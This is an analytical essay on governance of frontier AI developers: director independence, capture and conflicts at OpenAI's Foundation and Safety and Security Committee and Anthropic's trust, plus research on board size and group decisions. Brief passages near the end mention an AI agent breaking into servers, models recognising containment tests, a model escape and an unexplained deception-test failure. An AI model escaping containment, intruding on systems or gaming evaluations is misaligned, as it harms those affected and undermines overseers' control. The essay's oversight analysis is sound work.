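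Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the 2025 law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* (2026), rejecting arguments that it took away too much of the Court of Chancery's power and wrongly applied to past transactions. The case did not settle how much evidence defeats the presumption. Anthropic's directors could benefit from the presumption now that the company's shares are listed, and directors of OpenAI's PBC could after a listing. But it governs lawsuits over transactions, so it doesn't help an attorney general determine whether the people judging a model's safety are impartial.

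The best-known research on friendship in boardrooms suggests that stock exchanges' independence rules miss many ties between directors and chief executives. In *It pays to have friends* (2009), Hwang and Kim collected the backgrounds of directors and chief executives at America's hundred largest companies between 1996 and 2005. They looked for six links: the same university, region of origin, academic discipline, industry or military service, or a close connection through a third person. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two of these links.

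Hwang and Kim found that 87% of the boards they studied were independent by the usual standard, but only 62% were still independent under a stricter test that also counted social ties. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied that pay more closely to performance, and were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results.

These are correlations, and a powerful chief executive may both attract friendly directors and command high pay for other reasons. The measure is also crude, because people with similar backgrounds may be strangers or dislike each other. Bret Taylor and Sam Altman, for example, both studied computer science at Stanford and went on to run technology companies, so Taylor would probably count as socially tied to Altman even if they had never met before 2023.

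The measure would disqualify almost everyone who understands AI safety, because the field's senior researchers studied the same few disciplines at the same few universities and have often worked for the same companies. A board can use it to decide which candidates to ask about their friendships, but it would be foolish to reject candidates just because the measure flags them.

### Six of OpenAI's ten directors

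In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

| Director | Tie the critics counted | Decision it could bias most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy | Contracts with those companies |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models | Prices, access and competing products |
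| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer | Prices and the timing of releases |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers | A long pause |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer | Nubank's contract |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, a customer | BNY's contract |

The count shows how common these ties are but not how strong. For Vélez and Vince, the critics' evidence was that OpenAI's website profiles their banks as customers, which is little indication of how much the banks spend. If both banks could switch to another supplier in a few months, neither man would have much reason to fear offending Altman. A bank also has reason to worry about a model that can break into well-protected computer systems, so a banker might be more cautious about releasing one than a director with no ties.

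Ogunlesi's tie is harder to dismiss, though an exchange might miss it because exchanges look for payments between a director's company and the company he oversees. A data-center fund gains from demand for AI in general, whether or not OpenAI pays it. Ogunlesi could therefore be entirely independent of Altman and still have a reason to oppose anything that slowed the whole industry.

OpenAI calls every director except Altman independent in a June 2026 version of *Our structure*. Its agreement with California requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, and defines independence more strictly than Nasdaq does. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any "relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". But the PBC's own board decides who qualifies, and it has not published the standard it uses.

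All six directors with ties also sit on the PBC's nine-member board. OpenAI would count eight of the nine as independent, while its critics would count three: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If the two bankers also count as independent because their companies buy from OpenAI without depending on it, the total rises to five, a bare majority. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing what each director's company pays it or receives from it.

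Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* argued in October 2025 that four of the eight board members plausibly did not qualify as independent. The attorneys general apparently accepted the PBC's judgment of a director's independence as long as the director was not an employee or manager. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers who head companies that are its customers, which suggests it doesn't regard such ties as a serious problem.

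The SSC looks more independent than the full board. If its other members have not changed, D'Angelo is the only one of the five on the critics' list. He may have a second tie, however. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, reports that he, Altman and Greg Brockman held personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreement. A director with shares in a supplier and a company that resells the models has two reasons to prefer an early release. But D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so it would be odd to describe him as loyal to management.

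### Directors with two duties

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also vote on the PBC's board. OpenAI says that sharing directors helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance". This has some merit, since a director who sits on both boards hears more about the company and has a stronger legal right to its records.

On safety and security, the conflict should also be small, because both boards may consider only the mission. The conflict is much greater when one organization wants something from the other. The agreement with the California Attorney General gives the Foundation's board the final decision in disagreements over the staff and resources the PBC must supply. That is a strong power, but most of the people who would use it are also responsible for the PBC's budget.

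In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors who serve two companies owe undivided loyalty to both. Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two Signal executives who were also UOP directors prepared a study using UOP's information and concluded that Signal could profitably pay up to $24 a share. They showed the study to Signal's directors but not to UOP's independent directors, and Signal offered $21. The court added that the result might have been entirely different if UOP had let a committee of its independent directors negotiate.

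OpenAI could borrow that remedy by letting Foundation-only directors decide any dispute between the Foundation and the PBC. California instead requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, taught by outside lawyers and the PBC's own chief compliance officer. Training can help a director recognize a conflict, but it can't enable them to pursue two conflicting outcomes in a negotiation. It would also be better for the Foundation's own counsel to teach the course.

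Delaware's version of the duty to add a second Foundation-only director is easy to meet. It requires that at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the PBC's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano meet this requirement, and OpenAI appointed Christiano about six weeks before the late-October deadline.

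California's wording is less clear. It requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office at the deadline, Christiano counts. If it means in office when the agreement was signed in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the shared directors should have given up a PBC seat. OpenAI seems to have expected a director to do so, since *Our structure* describes a second director who would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

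The lenient reading, under which OpenAI kept its promise, is more sensible because the purpose was to have another overseer without duties to the PBC, and Christiano is one. *OpenAI Report Card* also accepts that his appointment met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum.

The strict reading would have changed more because it would have removed one of the shared directors from the PBC's board. The Foundation has eleven directors and a majority is six, so Kolter and Christiano need four votes from people who also serve the PBC.

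If Nakasone and Seligman sat only on the Foundation's board, D'Angelo would be the only SSC member with a duty to consider profit. But the PBC would lose two of the three voting directors who, by the critics' count, have no ties. OpenAI needs new directors without ties.

### Christiano's government job

Christiano has no vote on the PBC's board. He has not worked for OpenAI since 2021, so a stock exchange's three-year rule would not disqualify him. In his statement on joining, he wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior they can verify. His strong opinions about the danger of AI are not a conflict of interest, and we would expect a director on a safety committee to have views on the subject.

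His advisory job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a harder case. The OpenAI Foundation calls his withdrawal from some of the center's work a recusal, which means taking no part in a decision because of a conflict of interest. American law bars federal employees from working on particular matters that affect the finances of an organization whose board they sit on, so some of his withdrawal was probably compulsory.

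Christiano's promise to stay out of all model evaluations is wise. If he avoided only OpenAI's models, he could still help judge Anthropic's or Google's, and a harsh verdict on a competitor would benefit the company he oversees. He might also learn competitors' secrets.

The announcement does not explain whether his recusal from OpenAI-related matters still allows him to advise on general standards. A rule about how to test models for deception would affect OpenAI's costs and release dates as much as a single evaluation would. The center should publish the limits of his recusal, including whether it covers standards that OpenAI must follow.

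This recusal protects the government from Christiano's role at OpenAI, but the announcement includes no safeguard to keep his government role from affecting his oversight of OpenAI. If the SSC had to decide how to respond to the center's criticism of a model, Christiano would be judging his own colleagues' work. He could brief the committee on the technical question and let the others vote.

He also has lesser ties. He founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, started as a project, and he was once a trustee at Anthropic. These ties should be disclosed, but he needs to recuse himself only if the committee has to settle a dispute between METR and OpenAI. The Foundation should also state whether he kept any financial interest in OpenAI from his years as an employee.

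### Trustees who own no shares

Anthropic gave its trustees no financial stake, so they are probably more independent than most directors of frontier developers on whether to delay a profitable model. The chief executive also cannot simply appoint a friend to the trust.

The trustees' one-year terms and their consultation with the company weaken this protection. Short terms let the trust drop someone who does no work, but they also mean that trustees who want to stay need their colleagues' support every year. If the trustees also consult the company on renewals, management may have a say too. Outsiders don't know whether the company has ever talked the trustees out of a candidate.

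Anthropic could make the consultation safer by limiting it to written comments on a shortlist the trustees had already drawn up. A single term of four or five years would remove the need for annual decisions about renewal. It would also make a poor trustee harder to replace, so the other trustees would need the power to remove someone for neglect or misconduct.

### Do unconnected directors know enough?

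People with no ties to management, investors or the industry often know little about frontier AI. Duchin and colleagues found that outside directors can make a company perform worse when information about it is hard to get. A board that excluded everyone with a connection might consist of retired judges and generals who could not tell a good safety test from a bad one. Companies usually propose recusal or disclosure so they can keep knowledgeable directors who have ties.

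Recusal works when the conflict is narrow. Robin Vince can leave the room while the board discusses BNY's contract, and the board loses almost nothing. Recusal works badly when the person with the conflict is the one who understands the subject, or when the conflict affects most of the board. The government has lost Christiano's help with model evaluations, one of the things he knows best. If all six of the PBC directors with ties had to withdraw from a decision about a long pause, three would remain. For transactions in which most of a board has an interest, Delaware's 2025 law requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors to approve or recommend the deal for the law's protection from lawsuits to apply.

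Recusal also takes away a director's vote but not necessarily their influence. OpenAI's old board considered a large energy contract with Helion, in which Altman and Brockman had invested. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Shivon Zilis testified that they had disclosed their interests and did not vote. She still thought the deal was an outlier, because Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale. Zilis had close ties to Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and there may have been good reasons for the deal. But the directors who voted still had to work with a chief executive they knew would profit from it.

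Disclosure alone is an even weaker safeguard. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly, with help from advisers who had studied it closely. Advisers paid for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average, while those paid for high estimates suggested about $20. Advisers who were paid for high estimates and knew that the estimators would be told so suggested about $24. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

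Board decisions are very different from an experiment with coins in a jar, and directors deal with one another for years, so they have more chances to notice bias. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a declared conflict as solved. A chief executive who has told the board about a stake in a deal may feel freer to argue for it.

Separate staff come closest to answering the objection. If the SSC had its own analysts, its directors would not have to choose between relying on management and being industry insiders. The analysts would have conflicts of interest too, because the best candidates would come from frontier developers and might still own shares in them. The Foundation could require analysts to sell any shares they can and disclose the rest. It could also keep anyone who still holds valuable shares in a company away from decisions about that company. A permanent ban on returning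 to the industry would be excessive, since few good engineers would accept it.

Even with staff, an SSC made up entirely of people without ties would be a mistake. Members with no stake in a decision should hold a majority of the votes on it, while members with a conflict could answer questions and then leave before the others deliberate. The committee could publish a yearly list of who stepped aside, from what and why. An empty list would be hard to believe, given how many of OpenAI's directors have business in the industry.

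## Capture: how overseers come to side with management

Overseers are captured when they come to serve the interests, or adopt the outlook, of those they oversee. A director who joins a board with no ties to the company can still end up taking management's side on almost every question within a few years. This rarely involves anything like a bribe, and captured directors usually think they are being fair.

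Suppose a member of the SSC votes to delay a model because nobody can explain why it failed a test for deception. Three years later, she votes to release another model with the same unexplained failure. She has been captured if she has no better evidence than before and has simply come to like the company's scientists, depend on them, or think about delay as they do. It isn't capture if she studied the new results herself and agreed with management, or if she reasonably defers to the scientists because they have proved right about such failures several times. If she already owned shares in a chip supplier when she joined, she had a conflict of interest from the start and should have stayed out of both votes.

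Outsiders see the same vote in all four cases, so capture is easy to allege and hard to prove.

### Four ways it happens

Executives who influence appointments can pick agreeable directors and decline to renominate difficult ones. Directors who want to stay then have a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody threatens them.

Directors may also gain when the company does, for example if they own shares or hope for a well-paid job there. If a charity owns part of the company, its endowment can have the same effect.

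Part-time directors need managers to explain the business, and a director known for being difficult may get slower answers and fewer calls. Other directors can also discourage criticism. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), a survey of research on boards, describes a model in which a director who reports bad news about the chief executive risks losing their seat if the other directors disagree.

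Finally, overseers can absorb the industry's outlook. They hear the same arguments at every meeting, for example that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful competitor. That may be true, but a director who no longer asks for evidence has stopped supervising on that point. This can happen without any reward to the director, so rules about pay and disclosure won't prevent it.

### How success buys a friendlier board

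Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how a board can supervise a chief executive who helps choose its members. In their model, the directors first revise their opinion of the chief executive's ability based on the company's performance. They can then replace the chief executive or bargain with them over salary and who joins the board. Later, the directors decide whether to pay for more evidence about the chief executive, and they dismiss the chief executive if that evidence is bad enough.

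A more independent board is more likely to look for that evidence, so chief executives who enjoy the job want a less independent one. Those who have done well can ask for one because they are hard to replace. Adams and colleagues explain that directors concede independence more readily than money because they think the board is already about as independent as it should be. They therefore see almost no harm in a small reduction, whereas a raise costs the company its full amount.

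Some invented numbers make this clearer. Measure independence on a scale of 100, and suppose that giving up x points costs the company $10,000 × x². Suppose also that each point is worth $200,000 to the chief executive. The first point costs the company $10,000 and saves it $200,000 in salary. The board should keep conceding until one more point costs as much as it saves:

20,000x = 200,000, so x = 10

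The board gives up ten points of independence at a cost of $1 million and avoids paying $2 million. The directors are neither corrupt nor foolish, but they count only the company's losses. If each point also exposed outsiders to $200,000 of expected harm, the board should not concede any independence. A frontier AI developer could easily be in that position.

The evidence mostly fits the model. Adams and colleagues report one study in which chief executives with longer tenure and more shares had less independent boards, but another that found no significant relation between tenure and board independence.

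### Does high pay show that executives control boards?

Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried gave the best-known account of executives' power over directors in *Pay without Performance* (2004). They argued that directors, who are supposed to bargain over the chief executive's pay on behalf of shareholders, have little reason to bargain hard, because the chief executive can influence their renomination and do them favors, and a director with few shares loses almost nothing by overpaying. On their account, the main limit on pay is the outrage it might cause, so companies prefer forms of pay that outsiders barely notice, such as generous pensions.

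Critics replied that pay rose fastest in the 1990s, when boards were becoming more independent. The economist Kevin Murphy also pointed out that companies paid more to chief executives hired from outside, who had not yet had a chance to win over the board. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier attributed the roughly sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 to an equally large rise in the value of big companies. Tougher boards might even raise pay. In a model by Hermalin that Adams and colleagues describe, chief executives who face closer supervision work harder, are more likely to be fired and demand more pay in return.

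Bebchuk and Fried answered that the independence rules had barely changed who really chose directors, and that rising share prices had made investors less inclined to complain. Their critics still better explain why pay rose so much overall, but they do not show that any particular board bargained hard.

The point about outrage may apply more strongly to safety than to pay. A listed company has to publish what it pays its chief executive, but it usually doesn't have to announce that it shortened a safety test.

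### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Stock exchanges' tests of independence ignore who chose a director. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) therefore classes directors as co-opted if they joined after the chief executive took office, whether or not they counted as independent, and measures co-option as their share of the board. Across the roughly 1,500 American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1996 to 2010, on average 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% had joined after the chief executive.

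Where co-option was 32 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the link between poor share returns and the chief executive's dismissal was almost two thirds weaker. The chief executive's pay was 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year, and capital spending was 3% higher. The share of independent directors explained little by itself. Boards supervised more closely when they had more independent directors who had been on the board when it hired the chief executive.

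These correlations could have an innocent cause, since a good chief executive stays for years, sees many new directors arrive and rarely deserves dismissal. The results held when Coles and colleagues allowed for the chief executive's tenure and the directors' inexperience. Like Duchin and colleagues, they also used the 2002 rules, which required some companies to add independent directors. These directors arrived after the chief executive, so co-option rose for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's power. In this test, the effect on pay was still clear, but the effect on dismissals was only weakly significant and the effect on investment was no longer distinguishable from zero.

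Even if co-option causes weak supervision, that does not prove capture. Directors may have agreed to supervise less closely to keep a talented chief executive, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, or they may think that close supervision does harm. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports that such boards promote innovation by protecting managers' careers when experiments fail. At an AI developer, however, the same protection might cover a manager who gambles with other people's safety.

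Coles and colleagues also did not measure safety, and they had to guess which departures were dismissals. They counted every chief executive who left before turning 60 as dismissed.

### Who chose OpenAI's directors

By November 21, 2023, four days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, most of the staff had threatened to leave, and he had a strong bargaining position. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a text thread from that day, later an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, in which he and Microsoft's executives discussed possible directors. Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director, and asked the executives if they would accept it.

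Satya Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates for the board because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't suggested anyone with a background in safety, he said he didn't think safety was the problem.

Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Altman did not get everything he wanted. His comment on Summers, "id accept it given my conversations with him", reads like a concession, and D'Angelo, another director, had voted to dismiss him. Still, a chief executive was discussing his future overseers with the company's largest investor. The thread is good evidence of influence over appointments,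 but not of how the directors behaved once appointed.

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors, not counting Altman, have joined since his return. That share, 82%, is far above the 47% average in Coles and colleagues' sample. But Helen Toner also joined the board after Altman first became chief executive, and she voted to dismiss him, so the measure is a poor guide to how any one director will act. It is even less useful at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei has been chief executive from the start and every outside director arrived later.

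The later appointments are mixed evidence of capture. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the choice of David Vélez and Robin Vince to a possible stock market listing. Paul Christiano, by contrast, openly criticized OpenAI's progress on risk when he joined, and a chief executive who wanted only agreeable directors would hardly have welcomed him. OpenAI must have a nominating committee of independent directors for its public benefit corporation, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists or of who sits on it. OpenAI should publish the members' names and say who first proposed each new director.

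### What OpenAI's directors stand to gain

OpenAI's nonprofit paid its directors little or nothing in 2024. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* shows total pay of $14,076. Grantable's summary of the filing, *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, lists $12,933 for the treasurer and shows the outside directors at five hours of work with no pay shown. The return covers the year before OpenAI created its public benefit corporation, so it does not show how that company pays the same people.

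The form of directors' pay matters more than the amount, because directors paid in shares would lose money by delaying a profitable model. Altman once said he had taken no shares in OpenAI because the board needed a majority of directors with no stake (The Star, *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman*, 2024). OpenAI should disclose any shares its directors hold or expect to receive.

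Companies can also reward overseers with jobs. Fidji Simo joined OpenAI's board in March 2024, and the following year the company hired her to run its applications business. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar seems to have made a similar move from Anthropic's trust to Anthropic. Neither move shows that the person went easy on management, since companies naturally want to hire capable people they already know. But other overseers can see that such jobs are available.

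The Foundation's endowment gives even unpaid directors a reason to want OpenAI to prosper. At the end of 2025, it held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1% fall in the equity's value would cost the Foundation $1.4 billion. By comparison, it said in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) said the Foundation would gain additional ownership when the company reached a valuation milestone.

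Taylor presents this link between profit and charity as an advantage. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, the Eyes on OpenAI coalition wants the Foundation to diversify, mainly because its assets would shrink if valuations fell. Another reason to diversify is that a director who hopes to pay for medical research may come to see a delayed model as money taken from patients, a motive more sympathetic than greed and probably harder for the director to notice.

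### Anthropic's self-renewing trust

Anthropic's LTBT is better protected against the influence of financial rewards, since its trustees own no shares. Its weak points are how trustees are chosen and where they get their information. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees choose their successors. Because people tend to choose successors who think as they do, the first trustees could shape the trust long after they leave.

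Annual re-election and consultation with the company could make capture worse, because trustees who want to stay may soften their objections. But only one of the original trustees remains, so most have had little time to form close friendships with executives. Newcomers, however, depend more on management to explain what is going on.

When Richard Fontaine joined the trust, he said that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had made clear that Anthropic took the challenges seriously. He described the trust as helping the company's leaders "navigate critical decisions". That sounds more like advising than supervising, but it is weak evidence because people tend to be polite in press releases.

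The trust's failure to replace Jay Kreps promptly is more troubling, because it left the trust without its majority on the board. Captured trustees might have let that happen, but so might independent trustees who were busy or couldn't find a good candidate. The trust could help outsiders judge which explanation is right by publishing when it began its search and whether the company objected to any candidates.

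### Signs for and against

Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI's nonprofit might not be exercising the independent oversight the 2025 agreements were meant to secure. The best evidence against this is Zico Kolter's testimony that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had caused delays. But as of September 11, 2026, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

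A committee that never objects is not necessarily captured. Suppose a sound committee would object to one release in five and a captured one to one in fifty. The probability of ten releases in a row without an objection would be 11% (0.8¹⁰) for the sound committee and 82% (0.98¹⁰) for the captured one. Someone who had thought capture 10% likely should raise that estimate to about 46% after seeing such a record. But if the company prepared its releases so well that a sound committee would object to only one in twenty, the same record should raise the estimate only to about 13%. Outsiders therefore cannot judge capture from a count of objections without also knowing how good the proposals were.

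Other signs would be more informative.

| What to examine | Would suggest capture | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A director's views over time | Christiano drops his warnings without giving new evidence | He keeps objecting, or explains what changed his mind |
| Costly disagreements | The SSC withdraws objections as launch dates approach | It imposes a delay that executives openly opposed |
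| Second opinions on the same evidence | Outside experts often want a delay when the SSC does not | They are as often more lenient than the SSC as stricter |
| Nominations | Executives propose most of the successful candidates | Directors choose from a list executives did not draw up |

The second opinions would be the most useful because they account for the quality of each proposal. Twice a year, the SSC could give three outside experts the file from a past release without telling them what it had decided. OpenAI would have to give the experts security clearance and trust them with its secrets. The file should omit the model's name, because experts who knew which model it was might be influenced by how the release turned out.

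### Remedies and what they cost

Directors have less to fear from management if nobody can cut their terms short. SSC members could serve a single five-year term and lose their committee seats only for a proven breach of duty. The protection has to cover the committee seat because the other directors could otherwise move a troublesome member to another committee. As with longer terms for Anthropic's trustees, this would make it harder to replace a member who performed poorly or whose technical knowledge had gone out of date.

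Outside nomination would weaken executives' control over appointments the most. For example, a panel of universities and safety organizations could draw up a list of candidates for one SSC seat, and the Foundation would have to choose from it. Executives might confide less in a director they had no part in choosing, as the friendly-board model predicts. The panel could also become a target for lobbying, especially if its members received grants from AI companies.

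Rotation limits how long overseers and managers have to become friends. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. If one of the SSC's five members left each year, members would have an average of about two and a half years' experience. That is long enough to learn the job, but the committee would regularly lose people just as they became most useful. Permanent staff could preserve some of the departing members' knowledge, but staff can be captured too, so they may also need to rotate.

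Published dissents would let outsiders see whether anyone on the committee still disagreed with management. A member who opposed a release could publish the reasons six months later, with secrets removed. The other directors would find it harder to drop that person quietly. But members who expect publication may make speeches for the record or settle their differences in private calls before the meeting. After a stock market listing, a dissent could also move the share price and give plaintiffs material for lawsuits.

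Pay is easier to fix. OpenAI could give members of its Safety and Security Committee a flat cash fee, set before their term begins, and bar them from holding its shares and from working for it for two years after they leave. Directors without shares may care less about waste, but that hardly matters on a safety committee. The employment ban would deter some engineers who want to return to industry. A very generous fee would make members dependent on it, which is another reason to limit them to a single term.

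The Foundation could gradually sell some of its ordinary shares without giving up control, because its power to appoint directors comes from the separate Class N shares. It would miss some of the gains if OpenAI kept growing, and a hurried sale could lower the price of its remaining shares.

None of these measures would stop directors from absorbing the industry's outlook. To resist it, they need regular contact with well-informed people who disagree with management. The SSC could spend two afternoons a year with critics, including former employees, and ask them to attack one of its recent decisions. This would take perhaps ten hours of each member's time, and some of the criticism would be unfair.

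## Small groups deciding under pressure

A committee can schedule meetings with critics months ahead. But after an AI agent has broken into someone's servers, the same committee may have only a weekend to decide what to do, with incomplete logs and a chief executive who hopes to restart on Monday. The SSC would make that decision with five members. Does having so few members help a committee decide well under such pressure?

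A small committee has some clear advantages. Five people are easier to get onto a call than eleven, and in a two-hour meeting each has 24 minutes to speak instead of about 11. Each member also finds it harder to leave the reading to the other four. But five people cover fewer subjects, and a single absence or recusal removes a fifth of the committee.

### Board size and company value

Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Companies with larger boards had a lower Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, even after he controlled for size, industry, ownership and growth prospects. An earlier version, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, covered 792 companies and found that value fell as boards grew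 from four to ten directors and then leveled off. The SSC and Anthropic's seven-seat board are within that range.

*Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2008) found that Tobin's Q fell with board size in simple companies but rose in complex ones, which need more advice. The number of outside directors accounted for this pattern. The paper also found some evidence that research-intensive companies were worth more when insiders held a larger share of the seats. These findings suggest that a frontier developer should have a large board that includes several of its executives. That may be sound for a board that helps managers build products, but it is poor guidance for a committee that must be able to stop those managers.

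Neither study shows what would happen if a company changed the size of its board. As in the research on outside directors, trouble at a company may have led it to add seats. A complex company may have a large board because it is thriving and experienced people want to join. Companies choose their boards for reasons that also affect the company's value, and statistical controls can account only for the reasons that researchers think of and can measure.

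A German law provides a cleaner test of the effect of board size. Large German companies have a supervisory board that hires and monitors a separate management board. Since 1976, the law has required at least 12 supervisory directors at companies with 2,000 to 10,000 domestic employees, and at least 16 at companies just above 10,000. *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) compared companies on either side of the 10,000 line, most of which had exactly the minimum number of directors. The return on assets was 2 to 3 percentage points lower just above the line. When the law first took effect, returns at the affected companies also fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points relative to others.

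Jenter and colleagues found no sign that companies kept their workforce under 10,000 to avoid a bigger board. They could not establish why the larger boards did worse. The added directors seemed busier and less experienced, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Going from 12 directors to 16 is also different from going from five to seven, and none of these studies measured safety. They support the modest rule that, because an extra seat has drawbacks, a committee should add one only to get knowledge it lacks or to make sure enough members can attend.

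### When more votes help

There is an old mathematical argument for larger committees. Suppose each member has the same probability p of judging correctly whether a model is safe to release, and one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. A majority of five is then right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each member of a five-person board has a 70% chance of being right and they judge independently, a majority vote will be right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a board of three and 92% for a board of eleven.

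The calculation depends on members making errors independently, which they don't do when all their evidence comes from one briefing. If the briefing leaves out a failed test, everyone who relies on it will tend to err in the same direction. Suppose a misleading briefing cuts each member's accuracy to 40%. A majority of five is then right only 32% of the time, which is worse than one member alone, and a larger committee does even worse.

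In practice a committee doesn't know whether its briefing is sound or misleading. If, for example, one briefing in four is misleading, and members are right 80% of the time after a sound briefing and 40% of the time after a misleading one, each member is still right 70% of the time overall (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%). But their votes are no longer independent.

| Members | Independent errors | After a misleading briefing | When one briefing in four misleads |
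| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 80% |

In the last column, enlarging the committee from five members to eleven adds only about two percentage points. A committee of 1,001 would do worse, at 75%, because it would decide correctly after nearly every sound briefing but wrongly after nearly every misleading one.

A second source of evidence helps more than extra members. If two of the five members work from the original logs and keep their 70% accuracy when the briefing misleads the other three, the majority is right 54% of the time instead of 32%. The 54% doesn't include any gain from those two telling the others what they found.

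Remembering that they all read the same paper may not be enough for members to correct for a shared source. In three experiments reported in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), repetition of selected good and bad points biased people's judgments, even when the researchers had explicitly warned them to ignore it. A reassuring result that appears in the slides, the summary and the chief executive's opening remarks may feel like three pieces of evidence, though it comes from one test.

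### Facts that only one member knows

Directors also talk before they vote, and discussion ought to bring out what a briefing left out. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, a problem in which the facts everyone knows favor a worse choice and the facts that favor the best one are scattered among the members. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* illustrates it with three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each alone would say "guilty", by two facts to one, but together they have three exonerating facts against two and should say "not guilty".

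*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment, in which groups of four students had to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, although the group as a whole still had all the information. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Stasser and Titus had told all the students that other members of their group might have different information.

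In one version of the split condition, 61% of members preferred candidate B before they talked and 75% did afterward, so discussion led more of them to favor the wrong candidate. Probability explains part of this. If each of five members has a 20% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one knows comes up 20% of the time, and a fact that all five know comes up 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

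In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split between the members than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on what everybody already knew.

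Students choosing an imaginary president have little at stake and cannot phone anyone to check a fact, but the problem also occurs among professionals. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on group decisions in children's heart medicine, cites a study in which clinical teams made more wrong diagnoses when the relevant facts were split among their members.

*Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models also reproduce many of the same failures on a 2025 benchmark with 65 hidden-profile tasks. Newer models may do better, but a committee that asks several models to discuss a risk report should give each of them the whole file.

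The SSC looks prone to this. Its members come from machine learning, alignment, security, law and the technology business, and management briefs them all together. Suppose they hear that a model passed its containment test. Paul Christiano may be the only member who knows that similar models have recognized that kind of test, and Paul Nakasone the only one who knows that the network fault behind the last escape is hard to fix completely. Each might think his point is too minor to hold up the meeting when everyone else seems satisfied.

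The quality of a group's decision can depend on how much its members discuss facts that not all of them know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unshared information a group discussed, and not the time it spent on shared facts, affected the quality of its decision.

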